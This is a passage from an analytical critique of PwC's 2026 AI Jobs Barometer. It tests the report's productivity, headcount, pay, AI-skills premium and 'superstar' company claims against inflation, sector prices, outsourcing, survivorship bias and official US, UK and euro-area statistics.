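Prices rose in most countries between 2018 and 2025, and PwC describes no adjustment for inflation. If prices rose by 25%, for example, most of the growth PwC reported would be inflation. The 33.5% productivity growth at the most exposed companies would be 6.8% after inflation (1.335 ÷ 1.25 = 1.068), and the 24.0% growth at the least exposed would be a fall of 0.8% (1.240 ÷ 1.25 = 0.992).

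Inflation can't explain the gap, however, if it affected both groups equally. Revenue per employee at the most exposed companies would still have risen by 7.7% relative to the least exposed (1.068 ÷ 0.992 ≈ 1.077).

PwC's claim of "40% higher" growth depends on inflation. Correcting for it would have made the relative gap look larger and the "productivity boom" much smaller. If prices had risen by 10%, the two growth rates would be 21.4% and 12.7%, and PwC could have reported growth that was 68% higher. If prices had risen by 25%, one of the rates would be negative, so a percentage comparison between them would be meaningless.

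### Prices in mining, banking and insurance

Inflation matters more if prices moved differently in highly exposed sectors, such as insurance, than in less exposed ones, such as mining. After 2022, energy and many industrial metals became cheaper, while banks charged more for loans as interest rates rose and insurers raised their premiums. Either change could widen the gap even if workers produced no more than before.

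A coal mine with 1,000 workers might dig 2 million tonnes a year. At $150 a tonne, its revenue is $300,000 per employee. If the price falls to $100, that drops to $200,000, although each worker still digs 2,000 tonnes. If mines like this brought in 15% of the least exposed group's revenue, the fall in price would lower the whole group's revenue per employee by 5%, which is enough on its own to produce the relative rise of about 5% in PwC's figures between 2022 and 2025. Rising interest margins can increase a bank's revenue per employee. If a bank lends $10 billion and its margin over what it pays savers rises from 2% to 3%, its income rises from $200 million to $300 million with the same staff.

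Official data give some support to this explanation. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, calculated how much each American industry contributed to growth in output per hour, a measure that leaves out price changes. Mining's contribution was small or negative in the 2010s but clearly positive between mid-2022 and mid-2025. American miners were therefore producing more per hour while lower prices held down revenue at many mines, so PwC's measure could miss the improvement entirely.

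*Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports that finance and insurance reduced Britain's growth in output per hour in 2023–25. The industry is large and a strong adopter of AI. Batten suggests that statisticians may measure its output badly, or that other problems may have outweighed any gains from AI. Higher interest income could have raised British banks' revenue per employee in the same years.

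According to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*, Philip Lane of the European Central Bank (ECB) said that euro area firms with high AI intensity had stronger revenue growth than others, but that their advantage narrows when financial institutions are excluded.

Sector prices could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Energy prices fell most sharply in 2023, and many central banks were cutting interest rates by late 2024. If sector prices were the main cause, the gap should have opened in 2023, but it barely moved that year. Some delay is possible because banks reprice fixed-rate loans only when they expire. But PwC's sector figures show growth of only 23% in financial services over the whole period, so banks and insurers are unlikely to have raised the average for the most exposed companies.

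AI may itself affect prices. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes research in which firms that use AI significantly expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users expected theirs to. Such an increase would appear as higher productivity in PwC's measure. The effect on a whole sector would be small, since only 7% of euro area firms use AI significantly, according to Lane's *AI and the euro area economy*.

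### Companies that sell AI

A company can earn more because its customers use AI, whether or not its own staff do. For example, a cloud provider with 10,000 employees and $10 billion of revenue might open a data centre, hire 200 people and sell another $2 billion of computing power to AI users. Its revenue per employee would rise by 18%, even if its existing employees worked the same way as before.

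This explanation would fit the sector figures in PwC's supplements, where technology, media and telecoms grew far faster than any other sector. It also fits British statistics for the industries Batten treats as AI-producing. Batten found that computer programming and consultancy contributed 0.10 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 in 2010–19. Information services, which include cloud computing, went from reducing growth to adding 0.06 points.

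Çakır Melek and Miller found a similar change in the United States. Within the information sector, the gains shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications to publishing, which includes software, and to data processing and hosting. Within professional services, the gains were concentrated in two areas, one of which was computer systems design.

Two other studies suggest that much of AI's measured effect on productivity comes from developing AI and software. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already has a material effect on official US productivity figures, with a large contribution from software products and software research. ING's *The reasons behind Europe's productivity problem, and how to solve it* (2026) attributes about 40% of AI's overall productivity effect to the development of AI in the technology sector.

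Spending on AI grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, when the gap widened, so the timing fits both this explanation and PwC's. Revenue figures can't separate the two effects within a company either, because software developers both sell AI and use it heavily. AI would be behind the growth in either case, but the difference matters to an insurer reading the Barometer for advice, since buying AI wouldn't give it the growth of the company that sold it.

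### Outsourcing

Revenue per employee also rises when a company outsources work that its staff used to do. For example, a design agency with 100 employees and sales of $20 million a year has revenue of $200,000 per employee. If it transfers 20 of them to a contractor that charges $4 million a year for the same work, its revenue per employee rises by 25%, to $250,000. Its value added falls to $16 million, because the contractor's bill counts as a bought-in service, so value added per employee stays at $200,000. If the contractor charged less, value added per employee would rise too, but by less than revenue per employee.

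This effect remains when PwC adds up the revenue of a whole group. If the contractor belongs to the same group, the two companies still employ 100 people, but their combined revenue is now $24 million because the contractor's $4 million counts in both its own revenue and the agency's. Average revenue per employee rises by 20% with no change in output.

Spending on AI can have the same result. If the original agency spends $1 million a year on AI tools and doesn't replace five people who leave, its revenue per employee rises by about 5%. Its value added per employee stays the same ($19 million ÷ 95 = $200,000) because the AI spending offsets the reduction in staff. PwC's measure doesn't subtract the AI spending, so it shows a productivity gain.

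PwC doesn't report what the companies spend on outside services, so the Barometer can't show how much that spending affects revenue per employee. Ordinary outsourcing seems unlikely to have widened the gap. It would have had to accelerate after 2022, mainly at exposed companies, yet headcount has grown faster at those companies than at the least exposed ones every year since then. Purchases of AI and cloud services are a more likely source of distortion because they increased rapidly.

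Measuring value added instead of revenue would have avoided the problem, and PwC used official value-added figures in its 2024 edition. US statisticians also publish the data needed to study outsourcing by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts purchased services as an input to production, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) combines data on each industry's output and its purchases from others.

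### Exchange rates, the pandemic and older trends

Exchange rates could widen the gap if the two groups earn their revenue in different currencies. Suppose Japanese companies bring in 25% of the least exposed group's revenue and 5% of the most exposed group's. If the yen falls by 15% against the dollar, the least exposed group's revenue in dollars falls by 3.75% and the most exposed group's by 0.75%. The most exposed companies then appear to gain about 3% relative to the least exposed. A different mix of countries could narrow the gap instead. The steady widening is some evidence against this explanation, since exchange rates would have had to keep favouring the same group for three years. PwC could resolve the question by publishing the mix of countries in each group.

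The pandemic disrupted productivity figures. In the United States, output per hour rose sharply and then fell back. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, considers this swing mostly an artefact. For example, restaurants and similar businesses lost many workers, which raised the average output of everyone still working. The swing was over by mid-2022, and PwC measures growth from 2018, before it began, so it doesn't explain why the gap widened after 2022. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut jobs, which may have raised their revenue per employee. But headcount in the most exposed group as a whole rose every year after 2022, so layoffs can't have been the main reason.

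Trends that began before generative AI are a more serious possibility. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* assumes faster trend growth in sectors more exposed to AI. Çakır Melek and Miller found that the four industries that contributed most to American productivity growth after 2022 had also led in the 2010s, although their contributions nearly doubled on average. Even if PwC's early gap reflected such a trend, the trend would account for only about 2 points of the 5% relative rise since 2022 and wouldn't explain why the gap widened faster in 2024 and 2025.

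Makridis and Johnston explain the early lead differently. They compared American industries within states from 2017 to 2024, using differences in each industry's mix of occupations before the pandemic. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure, a typical difference between industries, raised real output by roughly 10% and employment by 3.9% by 2024. Output per worker therefore rose by about 6% (1.10 ÷ 1.039 ≈ 1.059). The gains began in 2021, and the researchers attribute this to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

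AI seems unlikely to have caused any of the lead that AI-exposed companies had in PwC's data before 2022, because few companies used AI in 2021 and GitHub offered Copilot only as a limited preview until June 2022. The shift to remote work and online services is at least as plausible a cause of gains that started in 2021.

An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis accounts for older trends more directly by comparing each industry's productivity growth with its own trend before the pandemic. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that for every additional percentage point of working time saved by generative AI, an industry's productivity growth was 2.7 points further above its old trend. This supports PwC's view that something new has happened in industries that use AI. But the correlation was only 0.32, so time savings account for about a tenth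 of the variation between industries. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large, since saving 1% of working time should raise output by about 1%. Unless workers understated the savings or AI also improved the quality of their work, these industries probably benefited from something else too.

### Companies missing from the sample

PwC acknowledges survivorship bias in a note under its headcount chart. It says the sample leaves out firms that "exited the market during the period", and that firms with consistent accounts may be larger or better-performing than the average business. PwC advises readers to rely on the difference between the two groups, not on their absolute growth. PwC doesn't repeat the note under its productivity chart, which uses the same companies.

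Comparing the two groups works only if companies in both failed at similar rates and performed similarly before they failed. Suppose there are 100 software companies and 100 waste companies, all of equal size. After 2022, revenue per employee rises 10% at companies that survive and falls 30% at those that later close. If ten software companies close, the software group's true growth is 6%. If two waste companies close, the waste group's is 9.2%. PwC would record 10% for both because it counts only survivors, and would miss the waste group's higher growth.

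Something like this may have happened after 2022, when higher interest rates made it harder for young technology companies to raise money. But many of them would have been too small for PwC's sample, and pooling gives little weight to the smallest companies that did qualify. PwC's rules also exclude successful newcomers, which makes growth in the exposed sectors look lower than it was. Anthropic, for example, cannot be in the sample because it started in 2021.

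Makridis and Johnston found large gains in exposed industries using data that cover more than 95% of US employers, including companies that opened or closed during the period. This is a partial check on survivorship bias, which may have changed the size of PwC's gap but is unlikely to have created it.

### What US productivity statistics show

Official figures for output per hour avoid several of these problems. Statisticians adjust them for price changes, and the data cover companies of all sizes and ages, not just long-lived ones with revenue above $50 million.

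The closest official comparison to PwC's is Davis's *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It ranks American sectors by AI exposure, using the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that PwC later updated. Since early 2024, output per hour has grown by 3.7% a year in the three most exposed sectors (information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services) and by 1.7% a year in the rest of the economy. The three sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of national productivity growth over the period.

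The result is close to PwC's. Two years at Davis's growth rates would raise productivity in the exposed sectors by about 4% relative to the rest. In PwC's data, the most exposed companies gained about 5% relative to the least exposed between 2023 and 2025. Davis's figures exclude the effects of general inflation, sector prices and exchange rates, so those factors are unlikely to explain such a gap in the United States. The growth of companies that sell AI could still explain it, since many of them belong to the information and technical services sectors.

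The link with productivity growth is weaker when measured by actual AI use. Çakır Melek and Miller found that industries with more AI users had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. They estimate that productivity grew about 4 percentage points a year faster in an industry where 30% of firms used AI than in one where 10% did. AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much their contributions to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, despite lower AI use. Retail and real estate were also among the four largest contributors.

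Researchers disagree about how widespread the recent growth is. Çakır Melek and Miller conclude that it isn't yet broad-based, because the weakest industries, which together produce about 64% of the economy's value added, made no net contribution to it. ING used the same data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and calls the growth broad-based, because the three leading sectors now account for about 64% of it, compared with around 90% in 2014–19. ING compared broad sectors, while Çakır Melek and Miller ranked detailed industries, and a few strong industries can raise a whole sector's average. ING also lists agriculture among the sectors with the strongest gains, although farm work has low exposure to AI.

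Investment helps to explain why exposed industries moved ahead. *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas, covers 59 US industries from 2021 to 2024 and uses the task-based exposure index by Eloundou and colleagues. Exposure had a strong positive relationship with growth in output per hour. Its relationship with total factor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and other inputs, was also positive but not statistically significant.

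More exposed industries had invested more in computers and similar equipment. The researchers' estimate implies that an industry's stock of such equipment grew by about 8% if half its tasks were exposed, and by about 1% if a fifth were. Having more equipment and software may largely explain why workers in exposed industries produced more. Some of the investment was presumably in AI, which would support PwC's explanation, but PwC's measure leaves out what it cost the companies.

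The latest national figures show no further acceleration in productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That is close to Syverson's figure of about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, which is up from 1.5% in the 2010s. In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates are volatile.

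National averages can't show whether productivity grew faster in AI-exposed industries, and the broad divisions in Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) releases offer only weak evidence. Manufacturing, which ranks low for exposure, raised productivity by 0.9% in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.2% for nonfarm businesses overall, according to the BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). But makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery matched the nonfarm figure, while productivity among makers of nondurable goods fell by 0.3%.

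The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* estimates that AI may have raised US productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, based on the time that workers said they had saved. In PwC's data, the most exposed companies gained about 2% relative to the least exposed over roughly the same period. The two figures are compatible, since a national average of 1.1% would combine larger gains in exposed sectors with smaller ones elsewhere. But the exposed companies' relative gain reached about 5% in 2025, so AI's effect would have had to more than double in a year to account for all of it.

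### Britain and the euro area

British statistics provide only tentative support for PwC's finding. Batten compared AI use in each industry with the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2010–19 and 2023–25. Industries with more AI users tended to improve more, but AI use explained only about 10% of the variation, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Administrative and support services, where much of the work is highly exposed to AI, were the second-largest contributor to recent productivity growth, but finance, which is also highly exposed, reduced it.

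Davis found no correlation between a sector's AI exposure and its recent productivity growth in the European Union. ING reports that productivity growth in the euro area has stagnated or slowed in most sectors, and Lane describes AI's overall effect there as still "limited and uncertain". This is a problem for PwC because its Barometer covers a dozen European countries and presents the gap as a global result. Separate figures for American and European companies would show whether the gap appears in both.

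Davis argues that Europe differs because it uses AI less. He measured use with Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person, where 1 is the world average. At the end of 2025, the United States scored 3.69 and the EU 1.85. Exposed sectors tended to do better in countries with higher scores, and their productivity growth was low in Germany and Spain, where use was low. Davis notes that this is a correlation, yet concludes that high AI use in the United States "is leading to high productivity growth" in exposed sectors. The index covers only one company's product, and countries that use Claude more may differ in other ways that help the same sectors.

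The American advantage could also reflect where AI companies are based. Most of the largest are in the United States or Asia, so their sales would raise productivity in exposed American sectors but do little for European ones. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. It compares industries by actual AI use instead of exposure and finds that productivity grew faster in industries that used AI more, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. If sales by AI companies were the only reason for this relationship, it should be much weaker in Europe. The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the faster growth.

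## Headcount, pay and the "superstar" companies

PwC cites two more results from the Orbis accounts to argue that the most exposed companies use AI to expand and that their workers share in the gains. Between 2018 and 2025, headcount rose by 52.2% at the most exposed companies and by 35.7% at the least exposed. Staff cost per employee, which PwC calls wages, rose by 24.4% at the most exposed companies and by 16.6% at the least exposed.

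| Growth since 2018 | Headcount, most exposed | Headcount, least exposed | Staff cost per employee, most exposed | Staff cost per employee, least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| 2023 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 2024 | 45.6% | 35.5% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
| 2025 | 52.2% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 16.6% |

The pay figures cover only the 38,961 companies with usable staff costs. PwC pooled each group, as it did for revenue per employee.

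### Headcount

In the introduction to its full report, PwC writes that headcount growth at the most exposed organisations is "double" that at the least exposed. Since 2018, growth has been about 1.5 times as high (52.2% compared with 35.7%, which PwC rounds to 52% and 36% in its press release). "Double" is correct for the period since 2022, when headcount grew by about 20% at the most exposed organisations and 10% at the least exposed, but PwC doesn't mention that period in the sentence.

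Total revenue, which is headcount multiplied by revenue per employee, rose by about 103% at the most exposed companies (1.522 × 1.335 = 2.03) and by about 68% at the least exposed (1.357 × 1.240 = 1.68). These are annual growth rates of 10.7% and 7.7% over seven years that included a pandemic. Whole sectors rarely grow that fast, so even the "least exposed" companies are an unusually successful group. Survivorship bias is one reason, and mergers may be another, since PwC describes no correction for them. If a manufacturer with 1,000 employees buys a competitor with 500, its headcount rises by 50% without creating any jobs.

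In both groups, extra staff account for about three-fifths of revenue growth, and higher revenue per employee accounts for the rest (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up). The most exposed companies grew more, but with much the same mix of new staff and extra revenue per person. That fits PwC's account of companies using AI to expand, and it fits equally well with stronger demand for software or insurance.

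Employment growth is much slower in American payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees at clients of ADP, a payroll company. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by only about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They ranked occupations by exposure, whereas PwC ranked sectors around the world, so the two sets of figures needn't match. Their sample also included only firms present throughout, where they found that employment grew faster than in national statistics, and PwC's companies are probably even less typical.

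Other evidence on total employment is mixed. Like PwC, Makridis and Johnston found that employment grew faster in more exposed industries. But *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. It cites research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the decline.

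Growth at the least exposed companies suddenly almost stopped in 2025. Their headcount rose by 0.1% that year, staff cost per employee by 0.7% and revenue per employee by 0.9%. At the most exposed companies, the same measures rose by between 3.6% and 4.5%. A slump in mining or construction could explain this, but all three measures would also stall together if PwC had substituted 2024 accounts for many of the least exposed companies. The number of substituted accounts matters a good deal because the headcount gap between the two groups widened from 10.1 to 16.5 points that year.

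### Whether workers shared the gains

PwC writes above its pay chart that the figures suggest "gains are shared with workers". Dividing the growth in staff cost per employee by the growth in revenue per employee shows how the share of revenue spent on staff has changed. That share fell by about 7% at the most exposed companies (1.244 ÷ 1.335 = 0.932) and by about 6% at the least exposed (1.166 ÷ 1.240 = 0.940). A company that spent 20% of its revenue on staff in 2018 would have spent about 18.6% in 2025 under the first pattern and 18.8% under the second. The calculation is approximate because the two samples differ.

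All of this fall happened before 2022. By then the share had dropped by about 11% in both groups, and it has since risen by 4.6% at the most exposed companies and 5.7% at the least exposed. Workers have therefore done better since AI use surged than before, but no better at exposed companies than elsewhere.

PwC's case looks stronger when the two groups of companies are compared. Revenue per employee at the most exposed companies rose by 7.7% relative to the least exposed, and staff cost per employee rose by 6.7%, so pay nearly kept up in percentage terms. The workers' gain looks smaller in dollars. If both groups had started with $100,000 of revenue and $20,000 of staff costs per employee, the most exposed companies would now have $9,500 more revenue per employee than the least exposed, and $1,560 more in staff costs. The accounts PwC used don't show how much of the remaining revenue went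 to suppliers, including AI suppliers, and how much went to owners.

PwC also writes that wage growth at the most exposed companies "has accelerated as productivity rises", but it was 8.5% in 2023, 1.2% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025. Pay at these companies hardly changed relative to pay at the least exposed companies between 2022 and 2024, then jumped in 2025. Pay may simply follow revenue after a year or so. However, much of the relative jump occurred because pay growth at the least exposed companies stopped, which looks suspicious.

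Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Take a company with 80 experienced employees on $90,000 and 20 juniors on $40,000, for an average of $80,000. If the company replaces ten departing juniors with experienced people, the average rises to $85,000. That increase of about 6% is close to the whole relative rise in PwC's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers in exposed occupations had adjusted the number of young people they employ, not base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which staff costs may include.

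### The 62% premium for AI skills

PwC presents a 62% pay premium for AI skills as further evidence that companies gain value from AI. It calculated the premium from the job advertisements. Within each sector, PwC compared the average salary in advertisements that list at least one AI skill, such as machine learning or prompt engineering, with the average in those that list none. It then averaged the result over 16 sectors.

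PwC's calculation compares jobs that require AI skills with all the other jobs in a sector, although the findings document describes it as comparing two lawyers, "only one of whom has AI skills". For example, a retailer might advertise 90 shop jobs at $30,000 and ten data jobs at $90,000, five of which require AI skills. The other 95 jobs would pay about $33,000 on average, so the AI premium would be 171%, even though AI skills add nothing to the pay of a data job. The largest premium PwC reports is 118% in consumer markets, where pay is likely to differ widely between jobs, compared with 16% in the public sector.

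PwC acknowledges, though not in the press release, that the estimates "do not control for" education, experience or location. Someone with a doctorate and ten years of work in San Francisco would earn more than a school leaver in a small town, regardless of AI skills.

Researchers who compare similar jobs find much smaller premiums. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, studied skills that had been rare in 2010–11, using 53 million American job advertisements from Lightcast, which also supplied PwC. Among advertisements from the same employer in the same year, those asking for a new AI skill offered about 7.6% more pay, after adjusting for occupation, county and the number of skills listed. The premium was about 9% for skills in building AI and about 4% for skills in using it. The overall premium fell to about 4% when the researchers compared jobs in the same occupation,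 industry and county.

British estimates vary more. *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by an Oxford researcher, reports a premium of 23% from more than 10 million advertisements. *LLM Meets Job Advertisements* (Rony, 2026), which uses advertisements from 2016 to 2022, finds a premium of about 9% among jobs that already required computing skills, after adjusting for occupation and region.

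Comparing jobs within one employer may remove part of a real effect, since a company that succeeds with AI might pay all its staff more. Even so, most of the 62% probably reflects which jobs call for AI skills. It can't show how much AI adds to a worker's output, let alone a company's.

### Entry-level jobs

A company can still hire fewer junior staff while it grows. PwC reports that job advertisements asking for up to two years of experience have stayed flat in the occupations most exposed to AI. Its chart is labelled "global" but covers only Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with American data making up about 73% of the total. PwC also reports that 49% of chief executives expect AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, while 12% expect it to reduce senior hiring.

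Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Employers hired fewer young workers in the exposed occupations but didn't dismiss more.

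PwC cites an earlier version of this study as finding "a 16% decline in entry level jobs". The 16% is relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes at each firm, so it does not mean that the number of entry-level jobs fell by 16%.

The same study helps explain how headcount can rise despite these losses. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a company can shed many of them and still grow.

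The researchers don't claim that AI caused the decline. It remains when they exclude technology firms, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from about 18 points to 9 when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. With all their adjustments it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education might be the real explanation, or AI might affect graduates most because it is best at what people learn from textbooks. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

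Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, comes closer to PwC's method because it measures exposure by industry. It uses government records to follow workers aged 22 to 24 in each industry and state. Over the ten quarters after the release of ChatGPT, their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries and stayed stable in less exposed ones. The main cause was again reduced hiring. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, and Tucker found some signs that the trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic. The young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly than in less exposed industries, which doesn't fit well with the claim that exposed companies share their gains with staff.

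Unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result. This is compatible with the earlier findings if some young people took less exposed jobs. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

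PwC reads the entry-level market more hopefully. It divides exposed American entry-level jobs into "seniorised" ones, which now require skills once typical of senior staff, and the rest. Between 2019 and 2025, advertisements for seniorised jobs grew by 35%, while those for the rest fell by 10%. PwC's reading is plausible. In a survey reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks were complex.

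But PwC's definition favours occupations that were growing anyway. It counts a skill as new to an occupation if no more than five entry-level advertisements mentioned it in 2019 and more than ten did in 2025. Suppose 1% of an occupation's entry-level advertisements mention mentoring in both years. If the number of advertisements grows from 500 to 1,100, mentions rise from 5 to 11 and mentoring counts as "new", though its share hasn't changed. PwC wants to show that seniorised jobs grow, but growth itself can make a job look seniorised. PwC could have avoided this by using the share of advertisements that mention each skill.

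### How PwC chose the "superstars"

The 163% figure has a similar but more serious problem. PwC defined the superstars, about 2,600 companies, as the fastest-growing fifth of the most exposed group, so they were bound to show fast growth. Any varied group of companies has a top fifth that grows far faster than the rest, whether or not the companies use AI.

The full report calls the superstars "the most productive fifth" of the most exposed companies, but they are selected by productivity growth, not by its level. A trading firm with steady revenue of $2 million per employee is highly productive but can't be a superstar because its productivity isn't growing. A call-centre operator whose revenue per employee rises from $30,000 to $80,000 qualifies easily, with growth of 167%.

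The following illustration shows how large a figure this kind of selection can produce. It assumes that growth in revenue per employee follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a few companies grow enormously. The median company grows by 33.5%, and the spread is 0.465 on a logarithmic scale. That puts about two-thirds of companies between a fall of 16% and a rise of 113% over seven years. The average for the top fifth is then:

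Average growth factor of the top fifth = median × e^(s²/2) × Φ(s − 0.842) ÷ 0.2

Here s is the spread, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.842 is the cutoff for the top fifth. With a median growth factor of 1.335, the result is about 2.63, or growth of 163%.

If growth in the least exposed group has the same spread around its 24.0% average, the top fifth of that group averages about 144%. These companies would be "superstars" in mining and waste treatment, and high AI exposure would explain none of their growth. The exposed superstars would be ahead by 7.7% (2.63 ÷ 2.44), the same relative lead as the exposed group as a whole. In the same illustration, the bottom fifth of the most exposed companies would have lost about 29% of their revenue per employee.

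The spread in this example is chosen to reproduce the 163%, so it doesn't reveal the true distribution, but it shows that the figure needs no special explanation. PwC hasn't published the top-fifth average for the least exposed companies, which would settle the matter. If that average were much lower than 144%, it would suggest that something does distinguish the exposed superstars.

PwC's claim that superstars achieve "5x higher" growth than the most exposed companies as a whole also probably compares two figures calculated in different ways. If both were simple averages, the superstars alone would contribute 32.6 points of the group's 33.5% growth (163 × 0.2). The other four-fifths of the group would have grown by only about 1% in seven years, far less than the least exposed companies. More likely, PwC averaged the growth rates of individual superstars but pooled revenue and staff across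 the most exposed quarter of companies, in which case dividing one figure by the other means little.

### Superstar headcount and pay

Headcount at the superstars grew by 44%, less than the 52% for the most exposed companies as a whole. PwC calls the two figures "roughly in line" and suggests that superstars in particular are using AI for more than cutting staff. A company with the superstars' average growth in both headcount and revenue per employee would have nearly quadrupled its revenue (1.44 × 2.63 = 3.8). PwC doesn't report how much of that growth came from mergers.

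Staff cost per employee rose by 68% at the superstars, which PwC takes as a sign that "AI-driven productivity gains are contributing to higher pay". But revenue per employee rose by 163%, so staff costs fell by about 36% relative to revenue (1.68 ÷ 2.63 = 0.64). By that ratio, the fastest-growing companies passed on the smallest share of their growth to staff.

Some of the link between pay and productivity may come from how they are calculated. PwC divides both revenue and staff costs by headcount, so an error in headcount moves both figures in the same direction. If a database recorded 1,000 employees for a company in 2018 and only its 500 head-office staff in 2025, revenue per employee and pay per employee would both double with no change in the business. Ranking companies by growth puts those with such errors near the top. These errors can't be the main explanation, because average headcount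 at the superstars rose, but a few hundred among 2,600 companies would noticeably raise both averages.

### Data that would show an effect of AI

PwC could test the superstars better with the accounts it already has, by picking the fastest-growing companies of 2022 and 2023 and measuring their growth in 2024 and 2025. Companies that had learned to use AI well should keep pulling ahead, while the lead of those that had been lucky or had merged with a competitor would stop growing or shrink. Running the same test on the least exposed companies would show whether lasting success is more common where AI is more useful.

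To link that success to AI, PwC would also need to know which companies use it and when they started. It could then check whether growth rose after adoption and compare adopters with similar companies in the same sector that hadn't adopted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such comparisons a promising direction, but warn that companies choose whether to adopt. A well-run company with money to spare may buy AI early and would have grown quickly without it. Companies may also change their hiring in anticipation of adopting AI. An adopter may take customers from a competitor, which widens the gap between the two without raising output overall.

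## Why PwC's 2024, 2025 and 2026 results differ

PwC's 2024 Barometer reported that productivity grew 4.8 times as fast in AI-exposed sectors as in less exposed ones. This headline ratio fell to about 3 in the 2025 edition and 1.4 in 2026. PwC changed the measure, the period and the groups it compared, so the drop doesn't show that AI's effect is fading. Results for the same years also differ widely, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

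### The three ratios

The 4.8 ratio in PwC's *2024 AI Jobs Barometer* comes from official statistics, not company accounts. PwC used figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for value added per worker in six broad sectors from 2018 to 2022. Growth averaged 4.3% in the three more exposed sectors (financial services, information technology and professional services) and 0.9% in the other three (construction, manufacturing, and a combined sector of retail, food services and transport).

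For the 2025 edition, PwC switched to measuring productivity as revenue per employee, using company accounts from the Orbis database. PwC's press release *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) reports that revenue per employee grew 27% from 2018 to 2024 in the industries most exposed to AI and 9% in the least exposed. To one decimal place, the figures are 27.0% and 8.5%, a ratio of 3.2.

| Edition | Measure and period | More or most exposed | Less or least exposed | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Relative rise |
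|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Value added per worker, 2018–2022 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | Revenue per employee, 2018–2024 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2 | 18.5 | 17.1% |
| 2026 | Revenue per employee, 2018–2025 | 33.5% | 24.0% | 1.4 | 9.5 | 7.7% |

The 2024 edition has the largest ratio and the smallest gap. Its ratio is high because the less exposed sectors grew by only 0.9%, which is a small number to divide by. If they had grown by 1.8%, the ratio would have halved to 2.4, but the gap would have narrowed by less than one percentage point.

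PwC also changed how it words the comparison, from "4.8x" in 2024 and "3x" in 2025 to "40% higher" in 2026. The 2026 result would be 1.4x in the earlier style, and the 2025 result would be 218% higher in the newer one. Readers comparing the editions could easily miss how far the ratio has fallen.

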